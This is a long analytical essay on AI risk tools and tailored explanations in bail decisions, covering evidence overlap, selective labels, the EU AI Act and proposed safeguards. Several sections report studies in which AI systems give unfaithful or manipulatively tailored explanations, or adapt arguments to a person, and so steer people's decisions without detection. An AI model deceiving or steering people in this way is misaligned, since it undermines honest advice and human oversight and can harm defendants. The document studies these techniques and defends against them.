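An AI that is useless alone can have a high marginal value. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and raises a flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 per cent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both raise a flag from independent evidence, the chance is 83 per cent. But an accurate AI that reads the same X-ray in the same way as an expert adds almost nothing to the expert's own reading.

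Amin and colleagues also prove, for squared error and similar measures, that the actual benefit of AI advice is its marginal value minus the loss from using it badly. One way to use advice badly is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a defendant's risk would be 10 per cent without an earlier arrest, and the arrest triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the risk to 25 per cent. If the AI's score also reflects the arrest and the judge treats the score as independent evidence, the judge triples the odds again, to 9:9, and puts the risk at 50 per cent.

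In their mathematical model, a person who double-counts always benefits from the AI when little of its evidence overlaps with their own. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the person does best without the AI until it becomes good enough to decide better alone. The model describes an idealised person, but it seems plausible that an explanation should show which of the AI's reasons the person has already counted and which are new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reach the related conclusion that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some ways of combining the AI and the person guarantee an improvement.

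### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these estimates depend on how past cases turned out, which is unknown for detained defendants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it affects many other screening decisions. A bank, for instance, can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

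Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied the problem with 90,732 Pennsylvania cases and models that predict missed court dates. They compared five ways of handling defendants whose behaviour detention had hidden:

- keep the recorded outcome, which is almost always that the defendant came to court
- assume that all of them would have failed to appear
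- leave them out
- leave them out but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them
- copy the outcomes of similar defendants who were free before trial.

Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can verify. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of learning algorithm did. It also changed which facts ranked among the 15 most important. Nine facts made the list under every method, but another twelve made it under only one to three.

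In the invented table, the entire value of 0.16 came from 20 detained defendants whose behaviour a real court would not have seen. All five methods would give the fact a value of zero. The first two treat all detained defendants as equally safe or equally dangerous, so the fact can't distinguish between them. The other three rely on released defendants, whose risk was 5 per cent without a charge and 15 per cent with one. Both figures are below the cautious judge's threshold of 16.7 per cent, so the fact never appears to change a decision.

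A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk tool's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The number of harmless defendants on whom the judge imposed cash bail equals the total number of harmless defendants minus those released without cash bail. Nobody knows that total, but randomisation makes it the same, on average, in both groups of cases. It therefore cancels out when researchers compare the groups' error rates, even though they can't calculate either rate alone.

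The tool made the judge agree with its recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. A court could test a tailored explanation in the same way. Such a test would show whether the explanation reduced errors, but not which information the judge had failed to use.

### Whose payoff counts

The value of a fact also depends on the payoffs, which differ between our two judges. For a judge who assigns equal losses of 5 to harm and needless detention, the threshold for detention is 50 per cent. No group in the table is that risky, so this judge should release everyone, and knowing how the arrest ended has no value for this decision.

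Here too, Guo and colleagues suggest checking every threshold. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at all of them, people with different priorities can agree on which is more informative. One image model passed this test in the X-ray demonstration. In the table, the fact has some value for any judge with a threshold between 5 and 40 per cent, so it would make sense for a system to mention it even if the judge's priorities were unknown.

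This check covers disagreements about how to weigh the two errors, but not about what else matters. If the circumstance-minded judge cares whether a sick father loses his carer, the payoff has to include that loss, and the records have to show which defendants care for someone. Otherwise the method will treat information about the father's illness as valuable only if it helps predict harm.

The method also counts any information that predicts the outcome as useful, even if no one should use it. In the deepfake data, people's judgements reflected whether a video showed a person with dark skin more strongly than the AI's predictions did. If race helped to predict new arrests in a court's records and a judge rightly ignored it, the method would list race as information the judge had missed. The court therefore has to decide which facts a judge may consider before anyone measures which ones the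 judge has not used.

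## When tailored explanations steer decisions

Steering means moving someone towards a decision by choosing or framing the reasons they are given, whether or not the decision improves. For example, a system that tailors facts to a judge can win the judge's agreement without improving the ruling, even if it presents only facts the judge is allowed to consider.

We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether an explanation is helping a judge or steering them. Suppose a judge and a system disagree in 100 cases, and the system is right in 60 of them. With a standard explanation, the judge switches to the system's answer 30 per cent of the time, whether or not the system is right. This corrects 18 mistakes and introduces 12, a net gain of 6. If a tailored explanation raises that rate to 50 per cent, for right and wrong answers alike, it corrects 30 mistakes and introduces 20, a net gain of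 10. But if the system had been right in only 40 of the cases, the standard explanation would have caused a net loss of 6 and the tailored one a net loss of 10.

A better explanation would help the judge tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose the system is again right in 60 cases, and the judge now switches in 50 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the rest. The judge switches 34 times, hardly more than the original 30, but the net gain is 26. In general, let a be the share of disagreements in which the system is right, r the rate at which the judge switches when it is right, and w the rate when it is wrong. The net gain per disagreement is

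a × r − (1 − a) × w.

An explanation that merely persuades makes people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. One that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones widens the gap between how often they accept each. For example, greying out irrelevant words in film reviews led readers to reject more of the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations that echo the recipient's own criteria

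Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, varied how closely an explanation matched the recipient while leaving the AI's answer unchanged. Their online experiment had 167 participants and three tasks. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (the objective task), whether a defendant would reoffend within two years (the high-stakes task), and whether someone would want to date a person again (the subjective task).

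Participants first made predictions without the AI, and the researchers inferred from these how much each person relied on each fact. In 50 further cases, participants decided, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and decided again. The explanation blended two sets of criteria:

criteria shown = α × the person's criteria + (1 − α) × the AI's criteria.

The explanation reflected only the AI's criteria at α = 0 and only the person's at α = 1. Participants saw ten cases at each of five levels of α and did not know the criteria were blended.

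We can apply the same formula to the burglary case. In this invented example, the circumstance-minded judge thinks the job should matter most.

| Fact | AI's real score | Score the judge would give | Explanation at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed court dates | −9 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Age 44 | −6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Earlier arrest | +5 | +1 | +2 |
| Steady job | −2 | −10 | −8 |
| Total | −12 | −12 | −12 |

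The blended scores still add up to the real difference between the man's risk and the average, so the list looks sound, but it shows the job as having four times its actual effect. This method changes the AI's reasons themselves, whereas Lai and colleagues chose which of its real reasons to emphasise.

In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when their own criteria made up at least three quarters of the blend (α ≥ 0.75). In the dating task, agreement also rose at α = 0.25. Chen and colleagues had already found that people agree more with explanations that fit their beliefs, but they sorted participants by two questions about the task. Yang and colleagues show that a system can produce the effect using criteria it infers for each person. Closer matching also made people more uniformly susceptible, so a judge can't rely on an independent temperament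 alone for protection.

These increases don't show that people decided better. At α = 1, the explanation only restates the person's own criteria. It contains nothing about how the AI reached its answer, so it gives the person no new way to tell whether the answer is right.

In the reoffending task, matching did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, but it raised their trust and satisfaction, most clearly at 0.75 and above. Yang and colleagues suggest that people stayed cautious because the stakes were high, and warn that the extra trust could lead people to over-rely on the AI without realizing it. The experiment was too short to show whether this happens. A judge who comes to trust a system because it seems to reason as they do may check its later recommendations less carefully.

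### The same facts, fitted to a person's life

An AI system can also steer people without giving a false reason. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American adults with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with a chatbot and ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymous. Throughout the conversation, participants could consult a card for each company with market data, a case for investing and a case against.

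The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.4, argued for one of the six possible rankings. The researchers assigned the rankings in rotation, regardless of the participant's circumstances or first ranking. The chatbot always followed the same six stages, from stating its ranking to summing up, and could use only the facts on the cards.

The chatbot adapted its style to personality for half of the participants, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. Independently, it adapted its arguments to circumstances and values for half of all participants. For this second group, every reply had to link a point about the companies to something in the person's life, such as their work, age, income or household. The table shows the effect of adapting the arguments.

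| | Arguments not adapted | Arguments adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's ranking (at most 200) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |

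Only the differences in changed rankings, movement and felt influence were statistically significant. Participants also rated the chatbot's moral trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability and response quality, and their willingness to use it again. None of these ratings changed detectably. The data are consistent with only small changes in most of them, though likeability may have fallen slightly.

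Adapting the style had no reliable effect on decisions. With an adapted style, 53.3 per cent of people changed their ranking, compared with 40.8 per cent without it, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested (p = .35). The style changes were harder to notice than the references to people's lives, so a stronger version might have had more effect.

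Adapting the arguments made the chatbot more persuasive, but it also persuaded people without adaptation. Among those who saw neither kind of adaptation, 26.7 per cent changed their ranking after hearing the chatbot's case.

### Why the stock experiment measures influence

Rahman and colleagues chose companies that an investor could reasonably put in any order. Investors may prefer different companies depending on whether they want steady returns or will accept risk for growth. If one ranking had been correct, the researchers could not easily have told whether a person who moved towards it had learned something or been persuaded.

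Because the researchers rotated the rankings without regard to people's circumstances, two people with the same job, income and values could hear arguments for opposite rankings, each presented as the one that suited their life. At most one of those rankings could suit them better, so the AI finding the right ranking for each person can't explain the greater movement. The chatbot connected people's circumstances to whichever ranking it had to defend, much as the language model in Park and colleagues' study used one value to argue for either side of a dilemma.

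The changes weren't necessarily harmful. A conversation can prompt someone to think harder about what they want, and some participants may have ended with a ranking they would be happier with, but the experiment didn't measure that. It also can't show what would happen with an AI whose recommendations were usually right, where the same added influence could improve decisions on average.

Rahman and colleagues found that participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's thought the AI's ranking was less right, but moved further towards it. This was partly because those who started closer had less room to move. As a share of the available room, people who started far away moved about as much as those who started nearby, so their lower opinion of the advice didn't make them noticeably more resistant.

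Expertise may make investors somewhat harder to steer. Beginner and intermediate investors felt more influenced than advanced and expert ones (5.14 against 4.29), and 52.0 per cent of the less experienced group changed their ranking, compared with 38.6 per cent of the more experienced. The difference in ranking changes was not significant after correction, and the researchers found no reliable sign that adapting the arguments worked differently in the two groups. The investors rated their own expertise and risked no money.

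### Explanations altered to change decisions

Researchers had shown earlier that explanations could mislead people with relevant training. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied bail decisions with law students, using a risk model they had deliberately made untrustworthy by having it rely on race and gender. Only 9 per cent of the students who saw the model itself would have trusted it enough to use it, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw only a misleading explanation that left out race and gender and cited facts they considered relevant.

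Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. The students judged whether to adopt a model rather than what to do about a defendant. The study is therefore most relevant to a court deciding whether to buy a system, and to how much the judge trusts it afterwards.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether a model of human behaviour could guide changes to an AI's explanations while its predictions stayed the same. Explanations altered to improve decisions made people more accurate in three of four tasks, including one about reoffending. Explanations altered to bias decisions led people to treat groups less fairly in several of the tasks. People did not rate either kind significantly differently from ordinary explanations for usefulness, transparency or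 trust.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. They base this on the ratings, which are weaker evidence than asking people directly whether an explanation seemed false. But their conclusion agrees with the stock experiment, where decisions also changed and ratings did not.

Their reoffending results also qualify those of Yang and colleagues, who found no significant change in agreement on a similar task when explanations merely resembled people's own criteria. Explanations designed around a particular decision did change people's decisions, so people can be steered even on a serious subject.

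The improvements mean that an unfaithful explanation can lead to better decisions. A judge who relied on one might rule more accurately but would give reasons on appeal that played no part in the system's estimate. The judge would also depend entirely on the intentions of whoever controlled the explanations, since the ratings don't show when the aim changes.

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) defend a milder form of steering. Their system leaves the explanations unchanged but emphasises some of them when it predicts that this will bring the user closer to the AI's suggestion. They compare this to a nudge, which guides people without taking away any option. In a simulated stock market, a robot emphasised explanations by raising its voice, swinging an arm and lighting up its eyes.

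Fukuchi and Yamada later sorted the 51 traders into four groups by their behaviour. The 16 who followed the AI most closely earned the most. Another 11 traded against its suggestions, especially in the first half, and did poorly. The researchers see this variety as a sign that people kept their freedom of choice. But the variety doesn't show that those who followed the AI's nudges knew what had influenced them. The AI's suggestions were also good throughout, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiment couldn't test whether people would resist a nudge towards a bad decision.

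### Why personalisation often adds little

The largest study of AI persuasion found almost no benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Giving the model information about the person increased its effect by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

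Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Instructing them to recast the issue in moral terms worked worse than the basic instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate.

Research on charity appeals is mixed too. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A system that mistook the circumstance-minded judge for a cautious one might likewise persuade that judge less than a standard explanation would.

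The stock experiment may have found a much larger effect than the political one partly because the headline figures measure different things. If two companies are almost level, a tiny change of opinion can flip their ranking, but the same change would barely register on a 100-point scale. The stock experiment also used such a scale to measure willingness to invest. On that scale, people moved towards the AI by the same amount whether or not it had adapted its arguments, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

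The two studies also compared different things. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political study, the simplest personalised version gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In the stock experiment, the chatbot had this information about everyone, including people for whom it did not adapt its arguments. Rahman and colleagues added details of the person's life and values, and required the chatbot to mention some of them in every reply. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because other versions in the political study also used demographic information and gained just as little.

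The studies also differed in how much new information the AI could supply. One model in the political study made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers asked it for facts, while the stock chatbot could use only what was on the cards. When an adviser has no new facts to offer, how it relates the existing ones to the person may matter more. People may also hold firmer views about politics than about three anonymous companies, and someone's age or income clearly affects how they should invest. Finally, the estimated effect is uncertain because it comes from 240 people. The odds of changing one's ranking were 2.8 times as high with adapted arguments, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 4.7 times.

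No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, bail hearings have some of the conditions that favour steering. The system works from a fixed file, the defendant is usually a stranger, and many cases are close. A mistake in a close case matters little by the judge's own weighing of risk and detention, but it may send the defendant to jail. A system that pushed every close case the same way would affect many defendants while changing judges' minds only slightly.

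Judges could be harder to steer than the participants in these studies, because they decide such cases for a living, hear lawyers on both sides and may have to defend their reasons. None of the experiments tested whether they are.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have proposed safeguards against several forms of steering. The table compares five of them.

| Safeguard | What it could catch or prevent | Evidence |
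|---|---|---|
| Checking faithfulness | False reasons or scores | Tests show that a common check is too weak |
| The same core facts for everyone | Omission of important facts | A partial test: steering occurred despite shared facts |
| The strongest opposing reason | One-sided selection | Related tests, none of them direct |
| Disclosure | Influence the recipient is unaware of | Several tests: influence usually persisted |
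| Measuring decisions as well as trust | Steering that ratings miss | Several experiments detected steering this way |

The misleading explanations in the study of law students matched 97 to 98 per cent of the model's predictions. Developers often use this match, called fidelity, as a sign that an explanation is accurate. But an explanation can match a model's predictions while giving different reasons for them, when one fact stands in for another, as a postcode can for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six students question the model from different angles, and only one trusted it. That is close to the 9 per cent who trusted the model after seeing it directly, but six people are too few to establish that questioning works.

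A stricter check is to change a fact and run the model again. If removing the man's job raises his predicted risk by two points, an explanation that attributes an eight-point reduction to the job is wrong. This check is less conclusive when another fact in the file provides similar information to the one removed.

Researchers who build systems that model their users have paid little attention to such checks. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots understand each other, and none of them examined whether an explanation matched the robot's actual reasoning. But even a perfect check would not have caught the steering in the stock experiment, because the chatbot could use accurate facts to persuade people.

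A court could require every explanation to include the same central facts, whatever else the system adds for a particular judge. In the bar-fight case, for example, both judges would hear about the treatment and the threat. This prevents the system from leaving out a fact that a judge's decision depends on.

This safeguard did not prevent steering in the stock experiment. Everyone had the same cards with the arguments for and against each company, yet adapted arguments still changed more rankings. The shared facts may have reduced the steering, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group without the cards.

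Recipients may also avoid facts they would rather not know. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. The core facts should therefore appear on the judge's screen by default, not behind a button, although the judge may still not read them.

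A system that recommends release could always state the best reason for detention. This would prevent it from giving reasons for only one side, but its effect would depend on how the opposing reason is presented. The stock chatbot also acknowledged strengths in the companies it ranked lower, then explained why the one it ranked first was better. Rahman and colleagues used this technique deliberately, because earlier research had found that an argument can be more persuasive when it acknowledges the other side.

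A reason against the system's recommendation may end up supporting the recommendation if the system chooses a weak one or rebuts it immediately. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, contrastive explanations mentioned the advantages of the alternative but did not reduce over-reliance. A better test would have a separate program or person choose the opposing reason and leave it unanswered, then measure whether judges reject more of the system's mistaken recommendations.

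**Disclosure.** After Yang and colleagues told participants about the blending, 71.8 per cent objected to it in high-stakes decisions, 95.2 per cent thought disclosure was necessary, and 64.7 per cent thought it should be compulsory. Participants wanted disclosure even in tasks where they found the blending more acceptable. These answers concern explanations that misrepresented the AI's reasons, and people might object less to a system that only chose which true reasons to put first.

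Disclosure may not work even if people want it. Rahman and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people learned that an AI had written a message, that it had personalised the message to them, or that a writing assistant was biased. None of these warnings eliminated the influence, though they may have reduced it. In their own experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants that the arguments were adapted, but participants noticed. They rated how far the advice drew on their situation at 5.57 out of 7 with adapted arguments and 3.39 without. With adapted arguments, they also said they felt more influenced, yet they still changed their rankings more often.

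*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between how people rate an AI and how much it influences them. A chatbot argued against the views of 24 people. In some conversations, it used their heart rate and pupil size, measured by a headset. Before people knew about this, they rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had the data (3.75 against 2.33 out of 7). After the researchers told them, the ratings fell, but the study found no sign that people's opinions moved less. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

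A notice that an explanation is personalised gives a judge little to act on. Rahman and colleagues propose that the system disclose which outcome the explanation promotes, whose objective that outcome serves, which personal information it used and how this changed the argument. They also suggest showing an untailored version alongside and letting people correct or remove the personal information. In the burglary case, the judge could see that the system had moved the job to the top because of past rulings, and that the job accounted for only two points of the risk estimate. These proposals still need testing.

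**Measuring decisions.** Trust ratings can miss a change in decisions or suggest one that didn't happen. In the stock experiment, decisions changed while ratings of the AI stayed the same, and in Yang and colleagues' reoffending task, trust rose while agreement with the AI stayed much the same. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance, by making people think before they accepted AI advice, received the worst ratings.

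Measurement can detect steering but doesn't prevent it. If the court records only how often judges follow the system, it will count steering as success. It should ask judges for a provisional decision before they see the explanation, then randomly assign a standard or tailored version. It can then compare how often judges change their decisions under each version. In real cases, though, it will rarely know which changes were improvements, because nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released.

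A court could get clearer evidence by testing judges on practice files in which the researchers had planted errors, such as an old conviction that belonged to someone else. If tailoring led judges to accept more of the sound recommendations and no more of the faulty ones, it would have helped them. If they accepted more of both, the court would know the explanations were steering them, even if every judge preferred the tailored version.

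## Should explanations to a judge adapt to that judge's leanings?

A court might hesitate to use tailored explanations even if its tests showed that they helped judges decide well, because other people also rely on the explanation. The defendant has to be able to answer it, and an appeal court may have to review the ruling that followed.

### The case for adapting

Bail law usually leaves judges some choice about how much risk to accept. A tool can estimate the risk at 18 per cent, but someone has to decide whether that is too high. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. If the law leaves that choice to the judge, an explanation based on the designers' view of acceptable risk interferes with it.

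Judges also have to catch the tool's mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random defendant who goes on to fail than to a random one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and even a tool at the top of the range would put more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. A judge may notice something the tool has no record of, such as remorse, but may also be swayed by a defendant's manner, which means little. To weigh what they see against the score, judges have to understand it in the few minutes a hearing allows. Those who have used the tool for years may not need to be told what the 18 per cent measures, but some judges do.

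*The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic predictions. At sentencing, the judge is the main user of the prediction and has to give reasons, avoid reversal on appeal and treat the defendant fairly. Deeks wants courts to work out case by case what an explanation must contain, considering whether it exposes error and bias and whether its audience can understand it. The audiences in the essay are judges, juries, plaintiffs and defendants, so it supports giving a judge a different explanation from a defendant, but not necessarily giving two judges different ones.

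Judges already receive tailored advice from people. A law clerk learns what a particular judge wants to know and prepares cases accordingly. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct lets judges consult court staff but requires them to try to avoid receiving facts that are not in the record. An AI system could follow the same rule. But a clerk works for one judge or a few, while a single system may advise every judge in a county.

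### The case against

Tailoring may reinforce a judge's leaning. If the system always begins with the criminal record for the cautious judge, that judge will hear less about jobs and housing and have fewer occasions to reconsider. The judge's next rulings may then lead the system to estimate that these circumstances matter even less to the judge. This loop is a conjecture, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review gives some reason to doubt that it would be strong, because risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But if judges give little weight to the tools, tailoring can't bring much benefit either.

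Tailoring explanations to the judge may also lead a court to describe similar defendants differently. Two men with almost identical files might appear before different judges on the same morning. The explanation given to one judge might begin with the defendant's earlier arrest, and the explanation given to the other with the defendant's job. Judges already treat similar cases differently, but tailoring would make the court's own advice reflect that inequality. The man whose arrest was mentioned first could fairly complain, even if both men were released.

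Adapting an explanation to a judge can also leave gaps in the record. If the judge already knows that the earlier arrest ended without a charge, the explanation may leave this out. The defence lawyer and the appeal court then can't tell from the explanation whether the judge knew.

In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask what people need to contest a ruling that a judge made with AI help, and compare several theories of fair procedure. On an economic view, an explanation is worth having if it prevents enough wrong rulings to justify its cost. On the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view, people have a right to a correct ruling even if society as a whole loses by it. Tailoring explanations to the judge could be acceptable on either view if it made rulings more accurate. Under theories based on dignity, what matters is whether the defendant can take part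 as a reasoning person. Under relational theories, it is whether the court treats everyone as an equal, including people with little money, time or technical knowledge. On these views, a correct ruling could still wrong a defendant who had no chance to respond to the information the judge received from the system.

Metikoš and van Domselaar favour the relational approach, but add that contesting a ruling must help to correct errors. They conclude that an explanation should be faithful, specific to the case and understandable to an ordinary litigant. A friendly but unfaithful explanation might leave people feeling fairly treated while errors go uncorrected.

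One objection is that nobody sees a human judge's real motives either. Litigants contest the reasons a judge states, so perhaps those reasons are enough here too, whatever the system told the judge. The difference is scale, because a fault in a shared tool affects every defendant it assesses. Another objection is that few defendants or lawyers can audit an AI system. That is true of its code, but a defendant needs no technical skill to notice that an explanation misstates how an arrest ended.

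### Knowledge, lawful weighing and bias

The strength of these arguments depends on what the system adapts to. A judge may lack a fact, weigh the facts in a way the law permits, or have a preference the law forbids. The burglary case can illustrate all three.

An explanation may need to fill a gap in the judge's knowledge. Suppose the judge believes the earlier arrest led to a conviction, when in fact it ended without a charge. Correcting this favours no leaning, and any judge should want to know it, whatever their leanings. The correction should name its source, and both lawyers can hear it because the court has no reason to keep it secret.

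Suppose instead that the cautious judge knows all this, accepts the 18 per cent figure and still wants to detain the man, having weighed the factors lawfully. The system may reasonably give the risk of a new offence separately, but it should not search for whatever public-safety argument will persuade the judge to release him.

*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes a role for AI that avoids this. It pairs a human "judge", meaning anyone who evaluates a result, with an AI "advocate" that presents evidence, trade-offs and alternatives. Because people at this stage often disagree about values rather than facts, the advocate has to state the value choices openly so that the judge deliberates instead of deferring. The name "advocate" could mislead in a courtroom, where advocates argue for one side.

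In the burglary case, the advocate could say that of 100 defendants with this risk, about 18 would miss court or offend again and 82 would do neither. The advocate could add that, by the formula for a judge's threshold, detention is the better choice only if the judge considers such a failure more than about 4.6 times as bad as needless detention (0.82 / 0.18). All judges can be given this same explanation, so the system doesn't need to model their leanings. The judge can also explain in the ruling how they weighed the two harms, and an appeal court can review that reasoning.

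Dasgupta and colleagues would also let people say what they object to in the reasoning, such as an assumption or a missing consequence. The judge who focuses on circumstances could object that the comparison ignores the man's job. Dasgupta and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiment, and judges may not find it natural to think in such ratios.

A judge's preference may be unlawful or biased. In the large city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law let judges consider only risk. Suppose the judge who gives weight to personal circumstances hears the burglary case there, and the man's sick father depends on him. Mentioning the father is useful by Harding and colleagues' measure, because it helps this judge reach a decision the judge will prefer. But it also encourages the judge to rule on grounds the law excludes.

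The same circumstance may still be lawful evidence of risk. The US federal Bail Reform Act requires judges to consider family ties, employment and health when they decide whether a defendant will return to court and whether the public will be safe. A man who looks after his father may be less likely to leave town. Where the law allows only risk to count, the system should therefore describe circumstances by how they affect the risk estimate. For example, it could state that the defendant's job lowers the estimate by two points and that his father's illness played no part in it. If a judge wrongly thinks that the law also protects the father, the system can cite the rule. If the judge knows the rule and wants to get around it, the system should not help, because a system that helped merciful judges get around the law would do the same for judges who are harsher than the law allows.

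Race is a clearer case. If a judge tends to detain men from one neighbourhood, a system that uses the judge's rulings to learn what the judge finds relevant may start to mention the neighbourhood first. Since rulings alone don't show why the judge made them, the court has to decide which facts an explanation may emphasise before the system learns anything about individual judges. Even a permitted fact, such as an unstable address, can stand in for a forbidden one, so the court would also have to check which defendants' explanations emphasise it.

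### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, including systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A system that recommends bail decisions very probably belongs on that list, although the European Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft when the lawyer Kowalski (2026) wrote about it in August.

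*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The current dates are as follows.

| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
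| Article 86 | Explaining to an affected person the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Giving the court the information it needs to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Enabling the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance and override it | 2 December 2027 |

It is unclear whether defendants can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027, even though that article applies earlier. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the article that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply until then. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Parliament's *AI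 Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that most of the technical standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

Other European law fills only part of the gap. As Metikoš and van Domselaar explain, the right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated decisions, so it doesn't help a defendant whose judge merely took advice. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, which requires judges to give reasons and to disclose relevant documents in the court's hands, but they found no case law on what this means for AI. (Bail falls mainly under the convention's separate right to liberty, which also requires that both sides be able to argue their case.)

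Guidance for judges can be more permissive. The judiciary of England and Wales reissued its guidance on AI in 2025. It makes judges personally responsible for what they produce with AI, but they generally need not describe the research behind a judgment, so the defence might never learn that a judge had seen a tailored explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court was stricter about risk scores at sentencing. It required that every judge receive the same written warnings about the tool's limitations and give independent reasons for the sentence.

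None of these rules mentions a judge's leanings. The AI Act fits information to the roles of the court that uses the system, the people who oversee it and the person the decision affects. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar approach in *What are the contextual factors?* It says people who use a model to make decisions should get explanations deep enough for them to reason from evidence and understand the model's limits, while auditors should get what their review requires. For people affected by a decision, it advises organisations to consider their expertise and meet the needs of the most vulnerable.

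The rules therefore support fitting an explanation to what people know and have to do, but leave open whether to fit it to what they prefer. Article 14's provision on over-reliance counts against tailoring that only makes people more likely to agree. The ban on manipulation might apply if an explanation deceived a judge into jailing someone, because the ban also covers harm to people other than the one deceived. It probably would not apply to a system that only changed the order of true facts.

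### A common record with an addition for the judge

A court could combine both approaches by giving everyone the same basic explanation and letting the system add a part for the individual judge. The common part would go to the judge, the defence and the prosecution, and would contain:

- the recommendation, the risk estimate and the outcomes it covers
- every fact the tool used, with its effect on the estimate and its source
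- relevant facts in the file that the tool did not use
- the strongest reason against the recommendation
- the value choice, such as the comparison of 18 and 82 defendants.

This is practical for many existing tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most are simple statistical formulas rather than machine-learning models. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool, uses nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers, so a court could print the whole calculation on one page. With a more complex model, the court would have to rely on approximations like LIME, which may not be faithful to the model. Metikoš and van Domselaar accept that requiring faithful explanations can mean using a simpler and less accurate model, though they cite work arguing that simple models can predict reoffending as well as complex ones.

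The addition could reorder the facts, define terms and give more detail on what the judge cares about, but it could not contain a fact or figure missing from the common part. The same rule applies to clerks. If the judge asked for something new, the answer would go into the common part, where both lawyers would see it before the ruling.

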